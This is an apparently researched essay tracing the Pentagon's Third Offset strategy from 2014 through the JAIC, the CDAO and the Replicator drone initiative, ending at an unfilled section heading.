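# From the Third Offset to Replicator: what became of the Pentagon's offset strategy after 2016

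## What the Third Offset was, and how the name was dropped

The Third Offset was an effort by the US Department of Defense to regain a military edge over China and Russia, mainly through artificial intelligence and autonomous machines. Robert Work led it as Deputy Secretary of Defense from 2014 to 2017. It was called the third because two Cold War programmes had also followed an offset strategy, a plan to cancel a rival's military advantage with a different kind of strength instead of matching it.

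In the early 1950s the Soviet Union had nearly three times the conventional ground forces of the United States and its key allies in Europe. President Dwight Eisenhower thought that matching them would cripple the American economy, so his administration relied on the threat of massive nuclear retaliation. The threat lost credibility as the Soviet arsenal grew. From the mid-1970s the Pentagon sought a non-nuclear way to counter the Soviet advantage in numbers. It settled on precision-guided weapons, stealth aircraft and better sensors, meant to let outnumbered NATO forces destroy the second wave of an attack before it reached the front.

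Nobody ever tried either answer against a Soviet invasion. The newer weapons did help a US-led coalition beat Iraq's large army within six weeks in 1991. China and Russia took note, and over the following decades they built long-range missiles, sensors and air defenses meant to keep US forces out of a region, an approach planners call anti-access/area denial (A2/AD). Work, a retired Marine artillery officer who had long argued for unmanned systems, became deputy secretary in May 2014 believing the American lead was nearly gone. That November, Secretary of Defense Chuck Hagel announced a Defense Innovation Initiative and said he expected it to grow into a third offset strategy.

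The earlier offsets were numbered only in retrospect. *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues, 2021), a RAND Corporation study for the Pentagon's historians, points out that no one in Eisenhower's day spoke of a First Offset. A few officials of the 1970s did talk of offsetting Soviet numbers, but the labels "First Offset" and "Second Offset" mostly helped Work and his allies make their case. Stephanie O'Sullivan, then the second-ranking US intelligence official and one of those allies, called the story a "myth" that helped him to inspire people. There were only two earlier cases, and neither was tested in the war it was meant for, so they are weak grounds for expecting technology to supply the next advantage too.

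### Four questions

James Hasik, a professor at the National Defense University, gives the strictest account of how an offset differs from ordinary modernisation. In *Beyond the Third Offset*, Hasik (2018) defines an offset strategy as one that deliberately sets asymmetric alternatives against a rival's known advantages. He adds that a real one would invest where Americans excel and the Chinese do not and could not. Greg Grant, who was Work's special assistant, told Manea (2025), in *Interview with Greg Grant*, that an offset is a deliberate response to a change in the military balance. He described it as a way of competing over many years and said it was never meant as a plan for fighting a war. Work himself repeatedly insisted that technology was not enough and had to come with new ways of fighting and organising.

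Four questions follow from these definitions:

1. Which rival advantage does the programme counter?
2. Is the answer different in kind?
3. Does it rest on a lead the rival cannot soon copy?
4. Do new concepts and organisations come with the technology?

Scholars disagree about which advantage the Third Offset was meant to counter. Gentile and colleagues at RAND hold that it targeted the particular difficulties of fighting China and Russia, above all their A2/AD weapons, whereas its two predecessors targeted a rival's numbers. Hasik thinks that both countries still challenge American planning through numbers and distance, much as the Soviets did. Grant's account partly reconciles these views. Work worried that China had reached parity and could now fire guided weapons as densely, as far and as accurately as the United States. This parity was alarming because any war over Taiwan would be fought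 next to the Chinese mainland, where China could mass everything it had while American forces crossed an ocean. Without an American lead in quality, numbers would matter again. Gentile and colleagues therefore seem right about what Work was targeting, though numbers were a large part of why he targeted it.

It is harder to say whether the American answer differed in kind from what rivals had. Work saw future war as a contest between battle networks, the linked sensors, command posts and weapons that find a target and strike it. More AI and autonomy in the American network would let commanders see, decide and shoot first, and would let machines take risks in place of people. This is a faster version of something China also has, and a smaller change in kind than answering tanks with atomic bombs. Grant recalls that Work also pressed for large numbers of cheap autonomous systems, because hypersonic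 missiles cost too much to buy in quantity, and that it was harder to get the department to focus on this idea. Grant was speaking in 2025, during the drone war in Ukraine, and hindsight may have sharpened the memory. Much of the early output was more modest. The Strategic Capabilities Office, which looked for new uses for existing weapons, adapted the SM-6 air-defense missile to attack ships. This was a useful improvement, but rivals already had long-range precision weapons. By one account the office's budget rose from $125 million in 2014 to $530 million in 2016.

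The Third Offset's weakest point was its need for a lead that a rival could not copy. In the Cold War the US government paid for most advanced military technology and could control its export. Matt Turpin, who advised the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the change to the RAND historians using the example of Teddy Ruxpin, a talking toy bear from the 1980s. Washington had blocked its export to the Soviet Union because of the electronics inside. Turpin said that by the mid-2010s China would have supplied those parts. AI and autonomy came largely from companies that sold to a world market, and Work conceded that a long-term technological advantage would be much harder to sustain than in the last century.

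The Pentagon quickly set up new organisations to go with the technology. Work created the Advanced Capabilities and Deterrence Panel, a quarterly meeting of 15 to 20 senior officials. It was supported by a working group of colonels and their civilian peers, known as the Breakfast Club, which met twice a month. In 2015 Hagel's successor, Ashton Carter, proposed what became the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx), an office for buying commercial technology in Silicon Valley. In April 2017 Work announced Project Maven, which used machine learning to sort through drone video.

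New concepts of war came more slowly. Work had made them one of his five lines of effort, along with strategy, innovation, wargaming and deciding what to reveal and what to conceal. He moved money for wargames into a central fund and required those who used it to share their findings. But the armed services feared that his ideas would lead to cuts in brigades, squadrons and ships, and in 2018 Hasik found much talk of machines but little work on doctrine or organisation. Grant is more favourable, tracing the Army's later concept of multi-domain battle, and some of the Marine Corps' rethinking, to meetings that Work convened.

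### How the name went

Work had been wary of a brand from the start. He later told the RAND historians that he might have done better to keep the duller name "Defense Innovation Initiative", because "Third Offset" provoked resistance. Many in the Pentagon thought they had heard the same ideas before, under names such as "Transformation" and "Revolution in Military Affairs". Officials also said in 2016 that no strategy document existed, so there was little on paper to defend.

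Kathleen Hicks and Andrew Hunter, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, saw the end coming in March 2017. Their article, Defense One's *What Will Replace the Third Offset?* (2017), predicted that the Trump administration was unlikely to keep its predecessor's term, and they did not much mind. They saw the Third Offset as the latest in a long line of frameworks that used innovation to get round a military problem. "Transformation" was their warning example. The word occurs 89 times in the Pentagon's 2001 defense review, and its meaning, they thought, lay entirely in the eye of the beholder. The Third Offset had begun almost as vaguely but had narrowed by late 2016 to a problem one could work on: deterring adversaries who had advanced battle networks. Hicks and Hunter wanted the next administration to keep that clarity under whatever name it liked. (As deputy secretary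 in 2023, Hicks would launch the Replicator drone initiative.)

The new Secretary of Defense, James Mattis, did not object to the content of the Third Offset. When asked in October 2017 whether it still existed, General Paul Selva, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said yes, but added that Mattis had told him it was only a method of getting capabilities on which new strategies could rest, not a strategy itself. That December, the Congressional Research Service's *What Next for the Third Offset Strategy?* (2017) noted that Mattis did not use the language of the Third Offset, though he spoke of innovation in hearings and in a speech at DIUx.

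Work had already left in July 2017. His successor, Patrick Shanahan, a former Boeing executive, preferred routine to disruption. Shanahan chaired the panel once, for a briefing on Project Maven that one participant credits with leading to the creation of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018. It is not quite clear when the panel ended. Gentile and colleagues say both groups wound down in 2017, but they also report Grant's recollection that the panel last met in June or July 2018. Either way, it ended within about a year of Work's departure. Shanahan did keep DIUx, making it permanent in August 2018 and dropping "Experimental" from its name.

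### What the 2018 strategy kept

In January 2018 Mattis issued a new National Defense Strategy, the Pentagon's periodic statement of priorities. The full text is classified, but the public version, the Department of Defense's *Summary of the 2018 National Defense Strategy* (2018), never describes the American approach as an offset. The word "offset" appears once, as a verb, in a passage on procurement, where Mattis writes that faster development and regular upgrades will make it "harder for competitors to offset our systems".

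Mattis's diagnosis, however, is very close to Work's. He names competition between states, ahead of terrorism, as the primary concern of US national security. He writes that American forces could once deploy when they wanted and operate how they wanted, but that every domain is now contested and some rivals are learning to target US battle networks. When Work was refining his ideas in 2013 and 2014, US officials still avoided calling China a competitor.

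The remedy is much broader. AI and autonomy appear in a list of new technologies meant to ensure that the United States can win future wars, alongside advanced computing, data analytics, robotics, directed energy, hypersonics and biotechnology. "Advanced autonomous systems" is also one of eight areas for investment, and under that heading the department promises to apply commercial breakthroughs rapidly. The other seven range from nuclear forces and missile defense to logistics. Mattis adds that the size of the force matters, as the services had been arguing against Work. All this may be sound policy, but it is a plan to improve nearly everything rather than to pick out one rival strength and answer it with something different.

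Mattis is franker about commercial technology than most advocates of an offset. Because many advances will come from the commercial sector, he writes, state competitors and non-state actors will have them too, and this could erode the superiority the country is used to. He argues that success now goes to whoever integrates a technology better and adapts its way of fighting, rather than to whoever develops it first. This is a reasonable answer to the problem of copying, since habits and organisations are harder to steal than code. But it makes the American advantage depend on something that Mattis lists among the department's failings in the same passage, where he complains that its processes are unresponsive and that it pursues exceptional performance at the expense of timely decisions. The only asset he describes as beyond any rival's power to match is the network of alliances, which Hicks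 and Hunter had called perhaps the greatest American asymmetric advantage the year before.

The strategy comes closest to Work's programme in its call for new concepts. Mattis writes that hardware alone does not define modernisation, and he asks for experiments, rigorous definition of future military problems and less predictable deployments. Hicks and Hunter had complained that such work struggled to get money and senior leaders' attention, and readers cannot tell from a public summary whether that changed.

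### Influence and success

Gentile and colleagues treat the 2018 strategy as proof of the Third Offset's influence. They propose three ways of judging the Third Offset's success: whether it offset Chinese and Russian capabilities, whether the 2018 strategy adopted its principles, and whether it brought the Pentagon and Silicon Valley closer together. They find that it succeeded on the last two, but say it is too early to tell whether it has offset anything or ever will.

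There is good evidence that the Third Offset influenced the strategy, though it falls short of proof. Much of it comes from interviews with people who ran the programme. Work regards the strategy as essentially the Third Offset, as one would expect of someone who ran it. Elbridge Colby is a better witness, because he held the strategy post in Mattis's Pentagon and had less reason to flatter the previous team. He told the RAND historians that the department could not have had the strategy without the Third Offset, though he noted that the new document was broader and less focused on technology. Grant describes one way this influence could have happened. Work stayed on under Mattis for six months, and the two men discussed what the strategy should address. But Gentile and colleagues admit that no one can show a direct link and that the shift might have happened anyway. Russia's seizure of Crimea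 and China's building in the South China Sea were changing minds in Washington independently of Work.

Cooperation with Silicon Valley is a weaker success than it looks. DIUx did learn to write contracts quickly, in about 60 days each. Under one $1.5 million contract, a small team of engineers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built drones that could enter a building and map it ahead of Navy SEALs. Raj Shah, who ran the office, told the RAND historians that the real value was in showing the Pentagon that it could buy differently. The historians judged that none of DIUx's projects amounted to the kind of shift that the name Third Offset evokes. Project Maven set off a revolt among Google employees who did not want their company in the business of war.

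More important, the Pentagon could adopt the offset strategy's ideas without offsetting China's military advantages. It could write competition with China into its strategy, list AI among its priorities and sign contracts with start-ups while the military balance kept getting worse. For an offset strategy, the only one of RAND's measures that counts is whether it offset those advantages, and RAND leaves that question open. Selva doubted that even the adoption would last. He warned that the ideas were enshrined in the department's strategy but not institutionalised more broadly, and that the next secretary might discard them, deliberately or not.

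Hasik doubts that AI and autonomy cancel the advantages that matter. He accepts that swarms of drones launched from long-range aircraft might make up for a local shortage of missiles or tanks, and cites a demonstration in which about a hundred tiny networked aircraft flew together. But robot armies and fleets can do only so much about distance unless they are permanently stationed in Eastern Europe and the Western Pacific. AI may also speed up decisions during a missile attack, but a ship would still carry a limited number of interceptors, which often cost more than the missiles they stop. Lasers and rail-guns would address that difference in cost more directly, though Hasik admits that engineers have been promising both for some fifty years.

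Hasik also argues that China might benefit more than the United States if autonomous precision weapons spread, because American expeditions depend on ports, airfields, aircraft carriers and great stocks of supplies, all of them concentrated targets. The Pentagon would then have paid to speed up its own disadvantage. He compares this to HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906, which made every other battleship obsolescent, including Britain's, and so almost gave Germany hope of catching up. He would rather the United States exploit geography through a distant blockade of China's sea trade, which would harm China economically without requiring a technological leap.

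These arguments do not refute RAND's finding about influence, since a programme can shape policy and still be built on the wrong technology. As Hasik concedes, the Second Offset relied on immature technologies and succeeded, so immaturity alone cannot count against AI. His point about copying is harder to answer, and both Work's own admission and Mattis's strategy support it.

The label survived outside government. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington policy group with Work among its advisers, published a proposal called "Offset-X" in 2022 and a successor, "Offset-X Evolved", in 2025. Its president, Ylli Bajraktari, had been one of Work's aides. In *Interview with Ylli Bajraktari* (Manea, 2025), he said a new offset should put AI, autonomy and the teaming of people with machines into service quickly and at scale, rather than seek the next technological revolution, because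 these technologies still define the era. He also wants command networks that keep working when communications fail, and software that units can update in the field. This is close to what Mattis wrote about integration in 2018, but under the old name. Under this approach, the United States would no longer hope to own a technology that China lacks. It would have to use the same technologies sooner and better than China, with an acquisition system that Bajraktari himself calls too slow.

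## The Pentagon's AI offices, from the JAIC to the CDAO

In April 2017, three months before he left office, Work set up the project that links the Third Offset most directly to the Pentagon's later AI offices. In a memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), he ordered a small team to bring machine learning into military intelligence. He justified the project by the need to keep American advantages over "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors", but the first task he gave the team was to help in the war against the Islamic State (ISIS).

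American drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Work told the Maven team, which reported directly to him, to label objects in the footage, build or buy software that could recognise them, and fit it into existing systems in 90-day sprints. The Pentagon reported in 2017 that the software would first look for 38 classes of object. Maven began with only six people, and forces fighting ISIS were soon using its software, according to an early account in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

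Maven suited Work's idea of war between battle networks because it shortened the time between a camera filming a target and a person acting on it. But its early success against ISIS, which had no dense air defenses, is weak evidence that AI could help near the Chinese coast, where slow drones that circle for hours would fare much worse. The project did show that the Pentagon could put new software into use within months. Maven's director, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, later ran the department's first central AI office.

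### The JAIC

The idea of such an office also dates from Work's time. GovAI's *JAIC* recounts that in October 2016 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, recommended a centralised, well-resourced organisation for applied AI. Patrick Shanahan, Work's successor and no relation of the general, created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) on June 27, 2018. His memorandum, quoted by the law firm Covington (2018), gave it the goal of "accelerating the delivery of AI-enabled capabilities", spreading their effect across the department and synchronising its AI work. The JAIC reported to the chief information officer, Dana Deasy, formerly of JPMorgan Chase. Military Times' *DoD stands up its artificial intelligence hub* (2018) reported that the centre would take over Maven and launch its first projects within 90 days.

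The JAIC had little power over the armed services. Projects under $15 million stayed entirely with the service or agency that ran them, according to Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018). The JAIC had the right to coordinate larger projects, but Deasy (2018), in *Department of Defense’s Artificial Intelligence Structure Investments and Applications*, told Congress that this did not include control over how the services carried out their projects or spent their money. The JAIC could press them to share tools, manage data properly and test their systems rigorously. Deasy expected it to take a greater role once it had the resources.

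Deasy listed four early projects: Maven's work on imagery, predicting when equipment would need maintenance, speeding up disaster relief, and detecting intruders on military networks. He chose to start the maintenance project with the Army's H-60 helicopters because there was enough data to train the software, the savings would be easy to measure, and Mattis wanted more aircraft ready to fly. He also expected the four projects to produce shared data, reusable tools and cloud services for everyone else.

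These were sensible places to learn, though none was aimed at a Chinese or Russian strength. The JAIC soon turned towards combat. Jack Shanahan said in August 2019 that its biggest effort in the next fiscal year would be manoeuvre and fires, the movement of forces and use of weapons. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon AI Leader Optimistic About More Money, New Projects in 2020* lists swarming systems and faster decisions about targets among the work he described.

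The JAIC received money quickly, but the Pentagon's planning for it was erratic. In June 2018 the Pentagon told Congress that the centre would cost about $1.7 billion over several years, according to Futurism. The Defense Information Systems Agency's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) shows nothing in the JAIC's research line for fiscal 2018 or 2019, a request of $208.8 million for 2020, and then only $34.1 million a year until 2024. The planned drop did not happen. Congress appropriated $242 million for 2020, and the Pentagon asked for $290 million for 2021, including operating costs, as Inside Defense reported. In 2021 Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin promised $1.5 billion over five years. Even so, most of the Pentagon's AI money and authority lay outside the JAIC. The centre's first large request was less than a quarter of the $927 million that the military sought for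 AI in 2020, by the count in FedScoop's *White House looks to fund DOD’s Joint AI Center*.

### What outside reviewers found

Congress and the JAIC's director asked RAND to judge how ready the Pentagon was to use AI on a large scale. *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2021) summarises the study, which first appeared in 2019. After dozens of interviews, the researchers found the department "significantly challenged" on all six dimensions they assessed: organisation, research, adoption, innovation, data and talent. Its AI strategy had no baselines or measures of progress, its data were often missing or unusable, and its testing methods could not ensure that AI systems would work safely. The JAIC lacked the authority, resources and visibility to do its job.

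RAND mainly recommended strengthening the JAIC, and Breaking Defense cautioned readers that the JAIC's director had a part in the study. The finding on authority is still convincing because it matches what Deasy had already told Congress. A more serious limit for anyone interested in offsets is that RAND's mandate excluded comparison with other countries, so the study could show that the Pentagon was using AI badly but not whether China was using it better.

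Tarraf and colleagues also estimated how long investments made in 2019 would take to reach wide use: up to five years for office systems such as health records, five to ten for tools that support missions, such as Maven, and more than ten for most AI built into weapons. If they were right, an offset that depended on autonomous weapons would not arrive before about 2030.

As of March 2020, the JAIC had hired staff and adopted ethical principles but had no reliable way to count the Pentagon's AI projects, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* (2020). The four defense organisations and two contractors that the auditors examined did not consistently require strong passwords or scan their networks for viruses. These gaps could have let an adversary steal technology meant to keep the United States ahead.

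The JAIC produced an inventory of the Pentagon's AI projects in 2021. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, found that most of the projects were still research. Only about 39 of the Navy's 215 projects drew on procurement money, as did 8 of roughly 125 at the combatant commands and other defense bodies, according to Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022). The inventory left out classified projects and those funded from operating budgets, so it probably understates how much AI was in use. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) added that the department had still not defined who was responsible for what.

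### The CDAO

By then Hicks, who had become deputy secretary, was already replacing the JAIC. AI software needs data, and in 2021 several offices were responsible for data. In May she issued what the Pentagon calls its data decrees, which required every part of the department to catalogue its data and the ways others could access them. In June she launched the AI and Data Acceleration initiative, which sent data teams to the combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations around the world. Her memorandum, *Accelerating Data and Artificial Intelligence for the Warfighter* (Department of Defense, 2021), ties the initiative to a plan for linking the services' command systems so that American forces could "orient, decide, and act faster than our competitors", much the same goal Work had for his battle network.

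On December 8, 2021, Hicks ordered the creation of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). It began work in February 2022, combining the JAIC with the chief data officer, the Defense Digital Service (which lent out software engineers), and Advana (a data platform that the Pentagon's comptroller had built to help with financial audits). The new office reported directly to the deputy secretary, a change that Hicks said would produce an "empowered" chief, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025). The direct reporting line dealt with part of RAND's complaint. The merger was not quite complete, because the law still required the chief data officer to report through the chief information officer.

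The office's role remained unclear despite its new rank. Hicks had wanted a formal charter by June 2022, but two years later it was still a draft, as was the plan for carrying out the Pentagon's 2023 AI strategy, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024). The office finished the plan, but not the charter, before the evaluation came out. It blamed the delays on the amount of coordination required and a shortage of staff to publish policy. Some officials admitted in interviews with the evaluators that people were confused about what the CDAO was for. GAO had also found in 2023 that the department had no common guidance on how to buy AI.

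In August 2025 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg moved the CDAO under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service calls this "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, by then retired, said the move signaled to the force that AI was not a priority. Supporters replied that it would bring research and use closer together. There was some reason to doubt this, because officials had reportedly found that the same arrangement limited the influence of the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), formerly DIUx, and Congress had later required DIU to report directly to the secretary. MeriTalk reported that the CDAO was also losing senior and technical staff.

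AI remained a priority. In mid-2025 the office signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and that December it opened GenAI.mil, a site that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial language models. The next month, in a six-page strategy from the Department of War (2026), Secretary Pete Hegseth told the whole department to become an "AI-first" force. He assigned the CDAO to support seven projects, including Swarm Forge, which looks for new ways of fighting with and against AI; Agent Network, which builds software agents to help direct attacks and plan campaigns; and Ender's Foundry, which develops simulations.

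Hegseth also gave the data decrees some force by requiring anyone who refuses the CDAO's request for data to justify the refusal to Michael within seven days. The JAIC never had a comparable power. Hegseth wants the military to have new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He also wants contracts to permit "any lawful use", which leaves companies little room for the kind of objections Google's employees raised about Maven. He puts speed before caution throughout, writing that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", although RAND had found that the department could not yet test AI well enough to know how large the alignment risks were.

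In November 2026 the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office, after President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". Its programmes continue under the new name, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The main ones are the War Data Platform, which Hegseth split off from Advana, and the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform built by Palantir. Cameron Stanley leads the office, with Andy Mapes as his deputy. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the office's website no longer lists anyone else and that the Pentagon would not say who runs the Maven programme. Hegseth's strategy mentions money from Congress's 2025 budget law but gives no sum for the office.

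### How far the offices serve an offset

None of the public documents behind these offices identifies a rival's advantage to offset. Deasy came closest in 2018, when he warned that Chinese and Russian spending on AI threatened to erode American advantages. Hegseth writes of building on an existing lead and mentions no country, though his strategy's classified annexes may. Both men start from an American strength they want to keep. Hegseth also repeatedly calls military AI a race, in which both sides pursue the same thing.

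The AI offices' data and software could support an offset but do not amount to one, since they also support payroll and helicopter repairs. A fair defense of the offices is that their job is to supply these tools and that others should decide how to use them. Deasy made this case from the beginning, and Work's faster battle network would certainly need a common store of data. The best recent example is Agent Network, which the CDAO launched with Indo-Pacific Command, the headquarters that would fight a war over Taiwan. The office planned to deploy its first targeting agents there within a year. But the Pentagon has not always relied on the central office when it wanted something closer to an offset. It bought the software for coordinating Replicator's drones through the DIU.

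The department also has problems with its data. Mapes told Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that none of the department's AI tools would succeed unless it put its own data in order. An inspector general's audit reported by MeriTalk in 2026 found that the CDAO had connected 78 of 387 non-financial systems to Advana without first making data-sharing agreements, and had too little assurance that the incoming data were accurate and complete. The office rejected 10 of the 12 recommendations and said it planned to rely less on such agreements. The War Data Platform passed an outside review of its financial controls that September, according to Newsroom America, but this does not show that its data about targets are reliable.

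Unlike Work and Mattis, Hegseth has an answer to the problem of rivals copying American technology. He lists computing power, model development, entrepreneurs and capital markets as American strengths, along with data from two decades of operations that "no other military can replicate". The commercial strengths are real, but many others can also use a model that the Pentagon gets within 30 days of its public release. The operational data is harder to copy, though much of it comes from wars like the one against ISIS and may be a poor guide to fighting China.

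The Pentagon's central AI office has had three names and three different superiors since 2018. Mike Groen, Jack Shanahan's successor at the JAIC, responded to the changes described in Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI* by saying he would celebrate when the Pentagon stopped drawing organisation charts and started writing code.

The 2026 strategy goes further than its predecessors in promoting new ways of fighting. Every service chief and combatant commander must appoint someone to develop AI and military concepts together, and exercises that make no serious use of AI may lose funding. Work had used his control of wargaming funds in a similar way. The CDAO reports that Swarm Forge, run with Special Operations Command, took new drones from development to trained operators in 90 days. RAND expected AI in weapons to take far longer, but it was estimating the time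 to full-scale use. A trial with one command also does not show that the much larger services will change how they fight.

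## The Replicator initiative, 2023 to 2025

On August 28, 2023, Hicks told a defense industry conference in Washington that the Pentagon would field "multiple thousands" of attritable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. "Attritable" means cheap enough to risk losing in action. The plan covered systems on land, in the air, on the sea and underwater, according to The Maritime Executive's *Pentagon Wants Thousands of Fighting Drones Built in Just Two Years* (2023). Hicks called it the Replicator initiative and said it would help overcome China's "biggest advantage, which is mass", meaning more ships, missiles and people, according to Defence Connect's *US officials detail ‘Replicator’ plan for attritable autonomous systems*.

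Unlike the AI offices, Replicator thus began from a named Chinese strength. Hicks, who had written in 2017 about what should replace the Third Offset, was less clear about the American answer. At the launch she promised to counter mass "with mass", according to Defense Daily's *DoD Aims To Build Thousands Of Autonomous Systems* (2023). The Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023) reports that in a second speech nine days later she said the one advantage China could never "blunt, steal, or copy" was American ingenuity. The first statement sounds like a promise to match a rival's strength in kind, which an offset strategy is supposed to avoid, and any country could make the second about its own people.

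The idea of precise mass connects Replicator to the offset strategy. Michael Horowitz, then a deputy assistant secretary of defense, uses the term for large numbers of cheap, accurate weapons. The guided weapons of the Second Offset were accurate but expensive, which limited how many the United States could buy. If cheap drones can find and hit their targets, a military can have both accuracy and numbers, and it can counter a larger fleet without building an equally large one.

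Horowitz also helped to judge whether the plan was feasible. *Move Fast and Scale*, a June 2026 history by Hicks and Aaron Sherman, who was her speechwriter, describes his advice as especially influential. His team knew which drones the services were already developing, which helped Hicks's advisers settle on a target of thousands within two years. The book adds that Hicks never thought precise mass would be enough by itself to defeat China. Sherman proposed the name Replicator, thinking of the replicators in *Star Trek*.

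Some experts doubted that mass was the right aim. At a hearing in October 2023, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, said that Replicator was "aiming at the wrong problem" (House Armed Services Committee, *Can It Work?*, 2024). In his written statement, Clark (2023) argued that China, fighting close to home, could field targets more cheaply than the United States could hit them. He wanted the Pentagon to combine drones with crewed ships and aircraft in ways that Chinese planners could not prepare for.

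Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security said at the same hearing that the United States did need mass, after decades of buying fewer and costlier weapons. He said Ukraine was reportedly losing 10,000 drones a month and replacing them with cheap commercial models. At that rate, 3,000 drones would last about nine days. Ukraine's drones were simpler than most of what the Pentagon had in mind, but the comparison still suggests that Replicator could only begin to provide the mass Scharre called for.

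### How the Pentagon chose the drones

Hicks thought the Pentagon was worst at getting from a working prototype to large-scale production. In June 2023 her adviser Joy Shanaberger suggested that senior leaders focus on delivering one capability quickly, as a demonstration to the rest of the department. Hicks chose drones partly because the services had neglected them for so long. She had watched the Navy scale back a planned carrier-based attack drone to a refuelling tanker. To stop anyone from weakening the new plan, she circulated an oversight charter that did not mention drones or the name Replicator.

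The process, which the Defense Innovation Unit's *Implementing the Department of Defense Replicator Initiative* (2023) describes in outline, had five steps:

1. Indo-Pacific Command identified the missions for which it needed drones.
2. The services nominated suitable systems from their existing programmes.
3. Teams across the Pentagon compared the nominations with those needs, while others studied production capacity, contracts and possible sources of money.
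4. A steering group led by Hicks and Admiral Christopher Grady, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, decided which systems to speed up.
5. The services bought them, and the DIU coordinated the work and brought disputes to the people who could settle them.

Most of the time saved came from doing steps in parallel. Normally a combatant command, the Joint Staff and a service each confirm in turn that a weapon meets a real need, sending a memorandum from one office to the next. Under Replicator they could confirm it together on a secure call. Hicks and Sherman say identifying needs and choosing systems usually takes one to two years. Hicks approved the first group of systems in December 2023, less than four months after her speech. The steering group met every quarter, and a working group under Doug Beck, the DIU's director, met about once a month. The DIU also invited companies to propose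 drones that the Pentagon did not yet have on contract.

Hicks chose to leave the buying to the services. Senate appropriators preferred this, and she believed that earlier crash programmes run from the secretary's office had little lasting effect. William Greenwalt of the American Enterprise Institute gave the House the opposite advice in *DOD's Replicator Program* (2023), saying the initiative would "undoubtedly fail" unless it escaped the normal acquisition and budget rules. The quick first selection is evidence against his prediction, though choosing a drone is much easier than getting a factory to build it and a unit to use it.

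*Is Replicator Replicable?* (Haley, Harteveldt and Kessler, 2025), a Harvard student study based on 29 interviews, found that the services resisted most when they learned that they would have to pay for much of the programme. Because of Hicks's secrecy, few people in the services knew what was coming, so the services were late to plan the training, maintenance and doctrine that the drones would need. One author had worked at the DIU, which makes these criticisms more credible.

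Hicks wanted the Pentagon to be able to use Replicator's process for other purchases after the drones, so her charter provided for one urgent military problem at a time, each with an 18-month sprint. Aditi Kumar, who was Beck's deputy, explained this aim in *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), a Brookings Institution panel discussion. She thought that the Pentagon's problem was culture more than money or legal authority, and that the DIU would not have brought about lasting change by doing all the work itself.

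### The money

Replicator's first round cost about $1 billion over two years, or roughly 0.06% of an $850 billion defense budget each year. Hicks had promised not to ask for new money in fiscal 2024, so the Pentagon turned to reprogramming, which moves appropriated money between purposes and needs Congress's approval above a set amount. Haley and colleagues put the request at $300 million. Appropriators instead cancelled the funding the Pentagon had offered to give up and put the money directly into the 2024 defense bill, which gave the amount for Replicator as "more than $200,000,000". Hicks and Sherman say the true figure was higher.

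Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House hearing, feared that the money for drones would come from missile budgets. If the secretary of defense could push only one thing through the bureaucracy in 18 months, he said, it should be long-range precision weapons. Hicks promised him that she would not take money from those weapons, and she and Sherman say the funding came from less important accounts that were underspending. Congress passed no regular defense budget for fiscal 2025. A $500 million item for attritable autonomous systems in the July 2025 budget law appears to have filled the funding gap.

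The Pentagon has never published the number of drones it ordered. If $1 billion bought 3,000, each would cost $333,000 on average, including software and integration. This is near the upper end of the range Hicks predicted in the Department of Defense's *Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks Media Round Table* of November 2023, which was tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars per unit. The real average could be higher, because Hicks required whoever nominated a system for the second group to find the money for it, and the $1 billion may not include all of that spending. The average is also a poor guide to the price of any single system, because the programme ranged from small reconnaissance drones to uncrewed boats.

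### What it bought

The Pentagon announced the first group, or tranche, in May 2024 and delivered the first systems later that month. It announced a second in November 2024, with more emphasis on the software that would let different drones communicate and work together. The systems it has named include:

- the Switchblade 600, made by AeroVironment, and the Altius-600, both loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target and then dive into it;
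- Anduril's Ghost-X and PDW's C-100, small reconnaissance drones that went to the Army;
- the Air Force's Enterprise Test Vehicle, a project to make long-range strikes cheaper.

By November 2024 the Pentagon had considered more than 500 hardware and software companies and made awards to more than 30. Three-quarters of the winners were not traditional defense contractors. This is a better record with new suppliers than DIUx had while Work was in office, although the number of contracts does not measure how much each company could produce.

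Replicator 2 was the first attempt to repeat the process. In September 2024, Secretary Austin assigned it to protect important bases and concentrations of troops from small drones. This time Hicks consulted the services before choosing the problem and telephoned each service secretary before the launch. But Replicator 2 had no public numerical target, and its 24-month period would begin only when Congress provided money for fiscal 2026. In August 2025, before that period began, Hegseth transferred its resources to a new counter-drone organisation, Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which announced its first Replicator 2 purchase in January 2026. The mission and the name survived, but the Pentagon never tested whether Hicks's steering group could meet a second deadline.

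### The dispute over delivery

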